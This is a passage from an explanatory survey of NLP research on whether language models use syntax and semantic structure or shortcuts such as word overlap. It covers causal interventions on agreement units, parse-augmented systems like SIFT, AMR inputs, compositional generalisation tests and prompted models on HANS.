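With the same vectors as before, (2, 1) becomes (−0.4, −2.2). Its dot product with w changes from 2 to −2, so the probe gives the opposite label with equal confidence. The part of the vector at right angles to w stays the same.

This kind of editing, which researchers call a counterfactual intervention, tests a more specific prediction than erasure does. Take "The lawyer who met the actors was late". If the model chooses the verb by the number of "lawyer", making that noun plural inside the model should raise the probability of "were" and lower that of "was". General damage to the vector might make the model worse at predicting words, but it would be unlikely to cause this particular shift from "was" to "were".

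Lampinen and colleagues used this kind of edit on their easy and hard features, but a language model's features are harder to separate. A noun's number affects its spelling, its verb and its likely neighbours. An edited vector may also be unlike any the model normally computes. Researchers can check for both problems by editing an unrelated feature by the same amount and testing whether predictions that shouldn't depend on the feature stay the same.

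### Units shared across kinds of agreement

Recent causal studies work with individual units, the separate numbers in a model's vectors. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights on the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP. For each set, they used 500 pairs to find the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other 500 pairs.

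Removing the units that respond to grammatical errors lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for the same number of random units. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral but only 0.8 in DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent. A model's choice therefore does not always depend on the units that respond to a grammatical error.

The study's main finding is that different types of agreement share units. In English, a verb agrees with its subject ("the lawyer sees"), a determiner with its noun ("these lawyers") and a reflexive pronoun with the noun it refers to ("the lawyers saw themselves"). The units for each type of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with those for the other two types, but only by 6% to 8% with those for other kinds of grammar. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 1%. The same pattern appeared in Russian and Chinese.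 Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more of the units for subject-verb agreement.

This sharing could help explain why a few counterexamples of one construction sometimes improve a model's answers on others, as in Min and colleagues' experiment. If several constructions depend on the same units, training that connects those units to the task should affect all of them. The link is speculative because Min and colleagues studied who did what to whom, which agreement only partly reveals. The overlap also comes from comparing the units that respond to each construction, which is weaker evidence than removing the units for one type of agreement and finding that the model fails on another.

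Kryvosheieva and colleagues place their study among other causal work on grammar. Mueller and colleagues (2022) used counterfactual interventions on units to study agreement. Boguraev and colleagues (2025) looked for mechanisms shared across constructions where a question word fills a gap later in the sentence. Duan and colleagues (2025) found that removing units that respond selectively to grammatical errors made models worse at predicting grammatical sentences.

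### From predicting words to labelling sentence pairs

These interventions are good evidence that language models use some grammar to predict words or prefer acceptable sentences. A verb's number helps determine the next word but rarely determines whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning can therefore leave the units that track agreement intact and still produce a model that labels sentence pairs by word overlap.

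There is much less causal evidence from fine-tuned semantic tasks. Ray Choudhury and colleagues ran one relevant test on Quoref, although it changes the text rather than the vectors. The fine-tuned model gave exactly the right answer to 66% of the questions, and to 55% after the researchers replaced every pronoun in the passages with a random string. For most of the questions it got right, the model evidently didn't need the pronouns, even though the dataset's designers wrote the questions to require coreference. The test is imperfect because a random string in place of "he" may still look like a reference to the last person mentioned.

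A counterfactual intervention on a model fine-tuned on MNLI would test the assumption more directly. Researchers would find how the model encodes who sees and who is seen in "The lawyer saw the actor", then swap the two roles inside the model without changing the words. Given the hypothesis "The actor saw the lawyer", a model that uses the roles should change its answer from "neutral" to "entailment", while one that relies on word overlap would answer "entailment" both before and after the swap.

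Exchanging the roles of two participants in a model's representations is harder than changing a noun from singular to plural. A role is a relation between a participant and a verb, so the model may spread it over several vectors. Exchanging the roles may also alter what the model encodes about word order, so a model that compares only word order might change its answer in the same way. Passives would help show whether the model uses roles or word order, because "The actor was seen by the lawyer" keeps the roles of "The lawyer saw the actor" but reverses the order of the nouns.

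## Comparisons with systems given linguistic structure

Interventions show whether a model uses the linguistic structure it already has. Researchers can also test end-to-end training by giving a system linguistic structure, usually as a parse, and checking whether its answers improve. If fine-tuning extracts everything the task requires, the parse should not improve the answers.

Several things can confuse this comparison. A parse may fail to help because the automatic parser made a mistake or because the system did not use the parse. If a parse does help, the improvement may come from the extra weights that networks that take parses as input usually have, whatever the parses contain. It may also come from the parser's training data, which is tens of thousands of sentences annotated by linguists, and not from information in the pre-trained representation that fine-tuning failed to use.

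### A semantic graph on top of RoBERTa

Wu and colleagues, whose probes had found predicate-argument structure harder to read from RoBERTa than syntax, built a system called SIFT that supplies this structure during fine-tuning. A parser first turns each sentence into a graph of semantic dependencies, with 59 types of link between words. RoBERTa computes its usual vectors, and SIFT averages the word pieces so that each word has one vector, h. A graph network then updates the vector of each word i using the words linked to it:

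new hᵢ = ReLU(W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ Wᵣ × average of the vectors linked to i by relation r).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network learns the weight matrices W₀ and Wᵣ during fine-tuning, with a separate Wᵣ for each type of link. When it updates the vector for "saw" in "The lawyer saw the actor", it applies one matrix to the vector for "lawyer" and another to the vector for "actor". In "The actor saw the lawyer", the matrices are swapped, so "saw" would get a different vector even if RoBERTa had given each word the same vector in both sentences.

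SIFT does this twice, so information can travel across two links. For a pair of sentences, it then compares the words of the two graphs and updates the vectors twice more. The output layer receives the result along with RoBERTa's vector for the whole input.

Wu and colleagues tested SIFT on eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They also built a version of SIFT that uses syntax trees. The table shows some of the scores for RoBERTa-base.

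| Dataset | Training examples | RoBERTa | With syntax | With semantic graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 2,700 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,500 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 363,000 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| MNLI (inference) | 392,000 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
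| **Average of all eight** | | **86.4** | **86.7** | **87.0** |

The gains are consistent but small. The largest, on RTE, is the least certain, because the test set here has only 278 pairs, so two points amount to about six pairs, and plain RoBERTa's scores varied by 1.6 points between runs. RoBERTa-large, which was pre-trained on the same text as RoBERTa-base, also gained 0.6 points on average, so a bigger network alone did not make the graphs redundant.

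Extra weights probably don't explain the improvement. SIFT adds between 3 million and 118 million weights to RoBERTa-base's 125 million, but the syntax version, with a similar graph network, gained only half as much. Ignoring link types lowered the average from 87.0 to 86.8.

The annotations weren't enough by themselves either. When Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the annotated graphs alongside each task, instead of giving it a graph of each sentence, the average score fell to 85.5, mostly because the RTE score fell to 71.1.

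Another version, SIFT-Light, trained a single RoBERTa with both a plain output layer and a graph-based one, then discarded the graph-based layer before testing. It averaged 86.7 with no parser at test time. The graphs therefore helped RoBERTa's own weights learn more from the same task labels, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had left some room for improvement.

### Little data and misleading data

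SIFT helped more when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on a small random part of MNLI.

| Training pairs | RoBERTa | SIFT | RoBERTa, new genres | SIFT, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 392,000 | 87.7% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 1,963 | 76.1% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 78.2% |
| 785 | 68.6% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 71.8% |
| 392 | 58.7% | 61.2% | 60.5% | 63.7% |

This is expected if features can be present in a representation without being easy to extract. A parser can help when RoBERTa has only a few hundred labels, because those are not enough for it to find all the useful structure. With hundreds of thousands of labels, even without a parser, RoBERTa learns almost everything that improves performance on MNLI.

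But models seldom need to track who did what to whom to do well on MNLI, and giving them the graph doesn't change that. On HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, SIFT improved accuracy on the non-entailments from 68.1% to 71.0% for lexical overlap and from 25.8% to 29.5% for subsequences. It still predicted entailment for most of the non-entailed subsequence pairs, a category that includes "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors", although a correct graph makes the difference explicit.

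On the third heuristic, accuracy went from 37.9% to 37.6%. Wu and colleagues had expected no gain there. In "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", the graph of "The actor slept" is part of the larger graph, and the right answer depends on the meaning of "if".

Results were also mixed on a separate set of 1,104 inference examples. SIFT did slightly better on predicate-argument structure and logic but slightly worse on word meanings and world knowledge. Wu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning through sparse graphs loses some of the knowledge encoded in RoBERTa.

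*Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) describes a simpler attempt, which added parses to BERT's input. Accuracy changed significantly on only a few of HANS's 30 templates. The parses helped on some structural examples, raising accuracy on one entailment template from 64.4% to 86.6%, but hurt on some examples that depend on particular words. The paper's preferred explanation is that fine-tuning did not teach BERT how to use the parses. SPINN, the older model that also received a parse, had failed on HANS in much the same way. A model can thus fail to use linguistic structure supplied in its input, as well as structure it has learned.

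### Learning to parse before learning the task

Glavaš and Vulić avoided extra weights and parser errors at test time by training the model itself to parse. They added a very simple parsing layer to BERT and RoBERTa so that most of the learning had to happen inside the pre-trained network. They then trained both models on an English treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-made syntax trees. The resulting parsers were about as good as the best at the time. Glavaš and Vulić then removed the parsing layer and fine-tuned the models on other tasks.

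| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 60.7 |
| BERT, trained to parse first | 84.4 | 56.7 | 91.9 | 58.8 |
| RoBERTa | 88.4 | 67.4 | 94.7 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, trained to parse first | 87.7 | 64.5 | 94.9 | 66.5 |

PAWS is a paraphrase test like PAWS-QQP, and SocialIQA has questions about social situations. Parsing brought no consistent gain on any of the four. BERT's score on HANS rose by 3.4 points and RoBERTa's fell by 2.9, but HANS scores can differ by that much between runs of the same training.

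Glavaš and Vulić repeated the experiment with the pre-trained weights frozen during parser training, so that only small added adapters learned syntax. The results were no better, so the original findings were not simply due to parser training overwriting what the models had learned in pre-training.

Lovering and colleagues had proposed a similar test of whether a model that first learns to parse needs fewer counterexamples to a shortcut. MNLI has few counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut, and parser training did not reliably help models learn from them. But Glavaš and Vulić did not vary the number of counterexamples or measure how much easier parser training had made it to extract the relevant grammar.

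Glavaš and Vulić found some gains in multilingual models that were trained to parse one language, then trained on a task in English and tested on it in the language they had learned to parse. To check whether syntax was responsible, they trained the same models to predict hidden words in the treebank's sentences, without the trees.

| Test of multilingual BERT | No extra training | Parsing | Word prediction |
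|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, French | 86.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| Paraphrase, Chinese | 76.4 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Cause and effect, Turkish | 52.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Cause and effect, Chinese | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.2 |

Most of the benefit came from training on more text in the language. Comparing only the first two columns would have made the benefit seem to come from syntax.

Glavaš and Vulić suggest that the structure in treebanks may differ from the structure these tasks need. Training BERT on parsing changed its upper layers about as much as training it on MNLI did, but in a different way. Wu and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, since semantic graphs helped RoBERTa more than syntax trees did.

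Whether other kinds of linguistic training seem to help depends on the comparison. *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) reports results for BERT trained on an intermediate task before the target task. Training on chunking, or dividing sentences into short phrases, raised accuracy on RTE from 60.9% to 64.7%. This gain is weak evidence for the value of syntax, because the average intermediate task raised accuracy to 67.2%, and another inference dataset raised it to 77.4%. Chunking also lowered the score on COPA, a test of cause and effect, from 67.0% to 57.1%.

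Linguistic training helps most clearly on a task that depends directly on linguistic features. Miaschi, Dell'Orletta and Venturi (2024), in *Linguistic Knowledge Can Enhance Encoder-Decoder Models (If You Let It)*, trained versions of T5 to predict how complex readers find a sentence. Some versions first learned to predict ten properties of sentences, such as the proportion of pronouns or subordinate clauses. When only 72 English or 120 Italian sentences had complexity ratings, this first step raised the correlation between the smallest models' predictions and the ratings by about 0.3. The advantage usually shrank with more ratings or larger models, and sometimes disappeared.

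The experiment favoured linguistic training, because Miaschi and colleagues chose the ten properties for their correlation with the complexity ratings. Some of the benefit may also have come from practice at outputting a number, which both steps required. In the multilingual models, training first on Italian sentences helped the models predict English complexity more than training first on English sentences did, so knowledge of English grammar can't be the whole explanation.

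### How much pre-training makes syntax redundant

If pre-training supplies syntax, a parse should be most useful to models with little pre-training. In *Shallow Syntax in Deep Water*, Swayamdipta, Peters and colleagues (2019) tested this with chunks, which divide a sentence into noun phrases, verb phrases and so on without showing how they fit together. A program can find chunks with about 97% accuracy, so errors should matter less than with full parses. The researchers added chunks to models with no pre-trained language model and to models built on a version of ELMo.

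| Task | No pre-training | With chunks | ELMo | ELMo with chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 88.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Finding names, finer types | 78.5 | 78.9 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| Phrase-structure parsing | 88.9 | 90.8 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment | 51.6 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 52.6 |

The effect is clearest in parsing, where chunks added 1.9 points without pre-training but only 0.2 with ELMo. ELMo had evidently learned most of the useful information in the chunks already. Swayamdipta and colleagues also pre-trained a model on chunked text. A probe could read chunks from its vectors more accurately than from ELMo's (96.9 against 92.2), but the model did no better on the four tasks, because making a feature easier to extract doesn't help if the task already gets enough of it.

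More recent work adds syntax to the part of a transformer that records word order. A transformer normally knows a word's position from its place in the sequence, which doesn't show that "move" and "folder" belong together in "Please move this large file to another folder". Riaz, Kim and Surdeanu (2026), in *Beyond Sequence Order*, give each word two tags from an automatic parse that indicate the direction in which it attaches to the rest of the sentence. In encoders such as RoBERTa, the tags simply add to the word's input vector. In Transformer-XL, a model that reads from left to right, they adjust how much attention one word pays to another:

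attention score = content + (1 + c) × position.

The content term depends on how well the two words match, and the position term depends on the distance between them. The value c depends on how well the first word matches the second word's syntactic tags, so syntax strengthens or weakens an existing preference for words at that distance.

Riaz and colleagues pre-trained each model with and without the tags. The average GLUE score rose by less than one point for three encoders, for example from 72.3 to 72.8 for RoBERTa-base. For Transformer-XL it rose from 68.2 to 73.8.

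These models learned from only 50 million tokens of text. The RoBERTa-base trained on this text scored 73.0% on MNLI, compared with 87.7% for the public version in Wu and colleagues' study. Adding syntax helped when text was scarce, but the gains may not carry over to models with ordinary amounts of pre-training.

Transformer-XL's larger gain may instead come from information the tags carry about later words. Its vector for a word can't depend on later words, but the parser reads the whole sentence before assigning the tags. The parser is also a pre-trained model, with 184 million weights, and Transformer-XL needs it at test time.

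### Semantic roles and the quality of the parse

Semantic role labelling most directly tests whether a system can work out who did what to whom. In *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave BERT syntax trees in two ways. In late fusion, a graph network uses the tree to process BERT's final vectors. In joint fusion, the attention layers throughout BERT use information from the tree.

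The table combines their results on news articles with those they quote from Strubell and colleagues (2018), whose older system could run with or without a parse. That system and BERT also differ in other ways, so the fair comparison is within each row.

| Starting point | No parse | Automatic parse | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 83.7 | 85.0 | 1.3 |
| ELMo | 86.1 | 86.9 | 0.8 |
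| BERT-base, joint fusion | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0.0 |

An automatic parse helps less as pre-training improves. Judged by this table alone, the assumption looks right, because BERT labels semantic roles as well without a parser as with one.

Human-made parses raised BERT's score from 87.5 to 91.0. Adding them to RoBERTa-large by late fusion raised its score by two points, from 89.5 without a parse. Fine-tuned models therefore still make role errors that a correct parse would prevent.

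This doesn't show that fine-tuning left two or three points' worth of syntax unused in the representation. The human parses contain annotators' judgements about the test sentences, which BERT may have had no way to infer. Annotators also marked the roles in this dataset on the same syntax trees, so the trees show where many of the labelled phrases begin and end.

The automatic parser attached 92.7% of words correctly, but its parses still didn't help. Sachan and colleagues suggest that a model trained with imperfect parses learns to ignore them. When they trained a model on human parses and tested it on automatic ones, its role-labelling F1 on a sentence rose by an average of 0.35 points for each point of parse accuracy. After training on automatic parses, it rose by only 0.08 points. The parser may also make its mistakes on sentences that are difficult for BERT, which would make the parses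 unreliable where BERT has the most room to improve.

*BiSyn-GAT+* (2022) also reports that a more accurate parser gave better results in judging a review's sentiment towards particular aspects of a product or service. But in Sachan and colleagues' experiments, even human parses did not help BERT find names. They used only automatic parses for extracting relations between people, places and organisations, where late fusion raised the score by 0.3 points and joint fusion lowered it by more than four.

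Linguists have long hoped that syntax would help systems handle unfamiliar kinds of text, since grammar changes less than vocabulary does. When systems trained on news labelled roles in other genres, pre-training helped more than syntax did. An older system with fixed word vectors lost 13.5% of its score without a parse and 11.0% with one. BERT lost only 6.9%, and human-made parses did not reduce that loss.

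### Coreference and meaning graphs

Earlier coreference resolution systems also depended on parsers. They used a parse to find phrases that might refer to something, then linked those phrases using hand-designed features. In *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, Lee, He and colleagues (2017) trained one network to consider stretches of text directly and match each to an earlier expression. It scored 67.2 F1 on the standard English benchmark, 1.5 points above the best earlier system. SpanBERT, a pre-trained model from 2020, reached 79.6 on the same benchmark with a similar design.

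Parsing into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) developed similarly. AMR describes a sentence as a graph of events, participants and the relations between them. "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor was seen by the lawyer" have the same graph, since AMR leaves out differences of wording. Earlier AMR parsers often used several modules and hand-written simplifications of the graphs. In *One SPRING to Rule Them Both*, Bevilacqua, Blloshmi and Navigli (2021) fine-tuned a pre-trained model to output the graph as text. Their parser improved on the best earlier result by 3.6 points of Smatch, which measures overlap with a human-made graph on a scale of 0 to 100.

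A 2022 parser built on BART, a pre-trained model that turns one text into another, scores about 83. Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) still used it in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* and described it as state of the art.

These results are good evidence that complex semantic tasks don't need a separate syntactic step, but they support only the weak reading of the assumption. The labels for role labelling, coreference and AMR mark linguistic structure explicitly, so a shortcut such as word overlap can't produce many correct answers, and training strongly favours the use of grammar. Training on MNLI's labels favours it much less. These systems also still depend on linguists, because they learn from linguists' annotations.

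*Joint Universal Syntactic and Semantic Parsing* (2021) reports that training on syntax improves semantic parsing slightly but consistently, and contrasts this with Glavaš and Vulić's results. The difference may come from the task, since a semantic graph corresponds closely to a syntax tree, while the answer to an inference question is a single label.

### Meaning graphs as input to larger models

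Developers can give a large language model AMR graphs produced by a parser along with the text. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, using prompts and no further training.

| Task | Text only | Change with AMR |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | 78.3 | −3.0 |
| Translation | 27.5 | −0.8 |
| Logical fallacies | 55.6 | −0.5 |
| Finding events in medical text | 39.7 | −3.9 |
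| Writing database queries | 43.8 | +0.6 |

The average effects are small, but many individual answers changed. On PAWS, adding the graphs changed 16% of GPT-4's answers from wrong to right and 20% from right to wrong. Jin and colleagues found it hard to predict which examples would benefit.

Parser errors don't seem to be the main problem. On 131 sentences with human-made graphs, results for finding names were similar with human and automatic graphs, although a test this small could miss a real difference. Jin and colleagues also checked GPT-4's reasoning on 50 paraphrase pairs. It listed the similarities and differences between the graphs almost perfectly, with an F1 of 97%, but its final answer agreed with its own list only 80% of the time, so the structure often didn't determine the answer even though GPT-4 could read it.

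AMR also leaves out important parts of meaning. It represents the idiom "swan song" as a kind of song, so the graph of "Her swan song disappointed her fans" is more like that of "Her bird song disappointed her fans" than that of "Her final performance disappointed her fans".

The effect of AMR may depend on the length of the text. Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025) found in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* that AMR often made smaller models worse on short texts but helped them summarise dialogues. The similarity between Llama 3.1 8B's summaries and the reference summaries rose from 66% to 76%.

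A model that has never trained on AMR may be unable to use it, so a fairer test includes fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported large gains from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on text with semantic graphs. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment, choosing the learning rate separately for each condition, and got very different results.

| Task | 2025 study: text only | 2025 study: with graphs | 2026 study: text only | 2026 study: with AMR |
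|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (SNLI) | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Sentiment | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Word senses | 67.0 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| Database queries | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |

The 2025 figures with graphs are averages over three kinds of graph, including AMR. The earlier gains mostly reflect a weak baseline. Even BERT gets about 91% on SNLI, so a score of 35.5 for a much larger model suggests something went wrong in training.

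Nguyen and colleagues compared text with and without AMR in 36 settings, covering nine tasks, two models and two ways of fine-tuning. Only two differences were statistically significant, one favoring AMR and one favoring text alone, which is about what chance would produce. First training the models to turn AMR into text did not help.

Many of these tasks leave little room for improvement, so the researchers also tried four harder ones with longer texts, including summarisation and logical reading comprehension, and again found no benefit. They then used the models' predictions to test whether AMR supplied relations that the models could not get from the text, and found that it did not.

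This is the best evidence that explicit meaning graphs are redundant for fine-tuned models of this size. But most test examples resemble the training examples, so a model that relied on shortcuts could still do well. The study does not show what happens when a shortcut fails, or when a sentence has a structure absent from the training data.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Tests of compositional generalization address the second case. A person who understands "The lawyer saw the actor" can also understand "The actor on the stage saw the lawyer", even if they have never seen "on the stage" after a subject. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests whether networks can do this. It trains them to turn artificial English sentences into logical formulas that record who did what to whom, then tests them on new kinds of sentences. Some use words in new roles, such as a noun that appeared only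 as a subject in training and is now an object. Others have new structures, such as more deeply nested clauses.

Transformers and older recurrent networks got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right but only 16% to 35% of the new combinations. A network can therefore learn to produce a full semantic analysis from end-to-end training without learning rules that extend to new combinations. The result doesn't test the assumption directly, because these networks had no pre-training.

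Part of the failure came from the training settings. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised a transformer's accuracy on the new combinations from 35% to 81%, partly by training for longer instead of stopping when accuracy on ordinary sentences levelled off. Longer training had also helped BERT on HANS. But 18 of the 21 types of new combination in COGS use familiar structures with words in new roles, so a model could score 86% without handling any new structures.

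SLOG (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends COGS with many more structural tests, for a total of 17 types. The best transformer got 40.6% right, even though some of the transformers tested were pre-trained. A parser designed to assemble a sentence's meaning from its parts, following a tree, got 70.8%.

Built-in structure helped far more on SLOG than added parses did on GLUE. The training sentences in SLOG are consistent with many rules, most of which give the wrong answer for a new structure. A parser that can only combine meanings along a tree excludes many of these wrong rules, while a transformer has to learn to prefer the right one. But the parser still failed on nearly 30% of the sentences, and its design suits artificial sentences with a small vocabulary better than ordinary text.

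## Large language models that are prompted instead of fine-tuned

Developers now often give a large language model a task without fine-tuning it. They put an instruction, a few solved examples or both in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. When the model picks up the task from the examples, researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so no training signal can connect a linguistic feature to the task. The assumption then becomes that a description of the task or a few examples will lead the model to use the right features among those it already computes.

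Prompting avoids biased fine-tuning labels and any distortion from fine-tuning. But pre-training text also has regularities that can serve as shortcuts, and the handful of examples in a prompt nearly always fits more than one rule. Developers also train most current models to follow instructions, using large collections of tasks. If these include natural language inference datasets, the models can learn the same shortcuts from them.

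### When the examples fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, repeated the test of which of two features a model uses, with prompting instead of fine-tuning. Each prompt had 16 examples labelled 0 or 1, and both features fitted the labels equally well. For example, every sentence pair labelled 1 might be an entailment with complete word overlap, and every pair labelled 0 might have neither property. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 examples where the two features implied different labels.

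The study compared davinci, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a later version trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often each model followed the competing feature instead of entailment on MNLI pairs. A score of 50% means no preference for either.

| Feature competing with entailment | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% |
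| Genre (government or telephone) | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

The later model preferred entailment in every case, although nothing in the prompt favoured it. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks. The two models also differ in their pre-training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction training.

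Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the intended feature. Text-davinci-002 followed that feature 59% of the time, on average, across tasks on inference, question answering and toxic comments. A written instruction raised this to 71%, and replacing half of the examples with counterexamples raised it to 69%. For davinci, the instruction added less than two percentage points and the counterexamples added 13. Instructions can therefore do what counterexamples do in fine-tuning, but only in a model that has learned to follow instructions.

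Some features were hard to get models to use, even with explicit instructions. When instructed to label MNLI pairs by word overlap, text-davinci-002 did so slightly less often than it had without the instruction.

### A rule of grammar from eight examples

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models pick up a grammatical rule from a prompt. One task was to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In each of the prompt's eight examples, such as "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", the correct auxiliary to move was also the first one in the sentence. In the test sentences, a different auxiliary came first. For example, "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks" should become a question beginning "Haven't my zebras", but a model that moves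 the first auxiliary would begin with "Have".

Most of the ten models did well on sentences like the examples in their prompts, but they varied widely on sentences that differed from them. Size didn't explain the differences, but models with more code in their pre-training text usually did better. GPT-4 and code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model trained on a lot of code, did best. Both scored about 97% when the examples included the steps of the solution written as a short program.

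The program used variable names such as "main_subject". When the researchers replaced these with nonsense words such as "wug", code-davinci-002's score fell to 76%, while GPT-4's stayed at 96%. The grammatical terms evidently helped code-davinci-002 retrieve grammatical information.

The models' mistakes suggest that the models used a shortcut learned in pre-training. When they chose the wrong auxiliary, they usually chose the one without a negation. For example, they turned "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak" into a question beginning "Has the unicorn". The examples didn't favor this choice, since half of their verbs were negative. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to prefer the more common form, because questions seldom begin with "hasn't".

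They also gave the models eight solved MNLI pairs followed by a pair from HANS. The table shows accuracy on HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, with McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT for comparison.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 48% | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | 99% | 70% | 74% |
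| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 99% | 78% | 27% |
| PaLM (540 billion weights) | 97% | 57% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM | 78% | 36% | 3% |

The lexical overlap pairs include subject-object swaps and passives, which test most directly whether a model identifies who did what to whom. By 2023, most of these prompted models got nearly all of the lexical overlap pairs right. They did much worse on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second. All five models got at least 92% of the entailments right, so they still leaned towards "entailment" on the other two heuristics.

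Flan-PaLM is PaLM with extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of instruction training better than Si and colleagues could. Here the training increased reliance on the shortcuts. This might be because the Flan collection includes a version of SNLI, which has annotation artifacts. The effect of instruction training probably depends on which tasks it includes.

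### Statements the model has already read

A model can also reach the right answer by recalling that the hypothesis is true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested three models on pairs such as the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one, giving "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the premise almost never supported the hypothesis.

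With random premises, GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41% of the hypotheses it had labeled true, but for only 19% of the rest. LLaMA-65B and PaLM were also about twice as likely to make this mistake when they had labeled the hypothesis true. About 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, but this can't easily explain a difference this large.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true changed the two figures only to 39% and 18%. An instruction can get a model to do the right task without stopping it from using a shortcut it learned in pre-training.

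Names seemed to help the models retrieve what they had memorised. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in true entailments with others of the same type, which did not change the right answer. GPT-3.5 correctly identified 92% of the entailments with their original names, 67% with rare substitutes and 55% with common ones.

McKenna and colleagues found a second shortcut, based on word frequency. General expressions tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the reverse. A model can often guess the direction of an entailment from which phrase is more common. With random premises and placeholders instead of names, the three models were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise used the rarer expression.

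To see how much these shortcuts mattered, the researchers compared pairs where relying on memory of the hypothesis gives the right label with pairs where it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on the first group and 11 on the second. In a smaller test that measured F1 instead, GPT-4 scored 85.1 on the first group and 67.6 on the second, where a classifier that accepts every pair would score 62.0.

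These shortcuts don't come from biased inference labels, because LLaMA and PaLM had only been pre-trained.

### Does reasoning in steps help?

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write intermediate steps before its answer. This might help a model use grammar it would otherwise not use, but results on HANS conflict. Mueller and colleagues added steps naming the subject, verb and object of each sentence to the examples in their prompts. Accuracy on the non-entailments fell from 81% to 59% for code-davinci-002, from 68% to 51% for Llama 2 and from 64% to 58% for GPT-4.

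*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* concludes the opposite, that step-by-step prompts notably reduce reliance on shortcuts. Its prompts let the models choose their own steps instead of giving them a pattern to copy. The table shows its results for prompts without solved examples, averaged over the three HANS heuristics.

| Model | Entailments, direct | Non-entailments, direct | Entailments, in steps | Non-entailments, in steps |
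|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 85% | 96% | 85% |
| Gemini-Pro | 83% | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 82% | 77% | 72% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 98% | 16% | 55% | 58% |

When LLaMA2-Chat-13B reasoned in steps, it no longer used the shortcut of favouring "entailment", but its answers were close to guessing and its overall accuracy stayed at about 57%. Gemini-Pro became more balanced and slightly less accurate, and only Mistral-7B clearly improved. For these models, a smaller bias towards one label is poor evidence that reasoning made them use more grammar.

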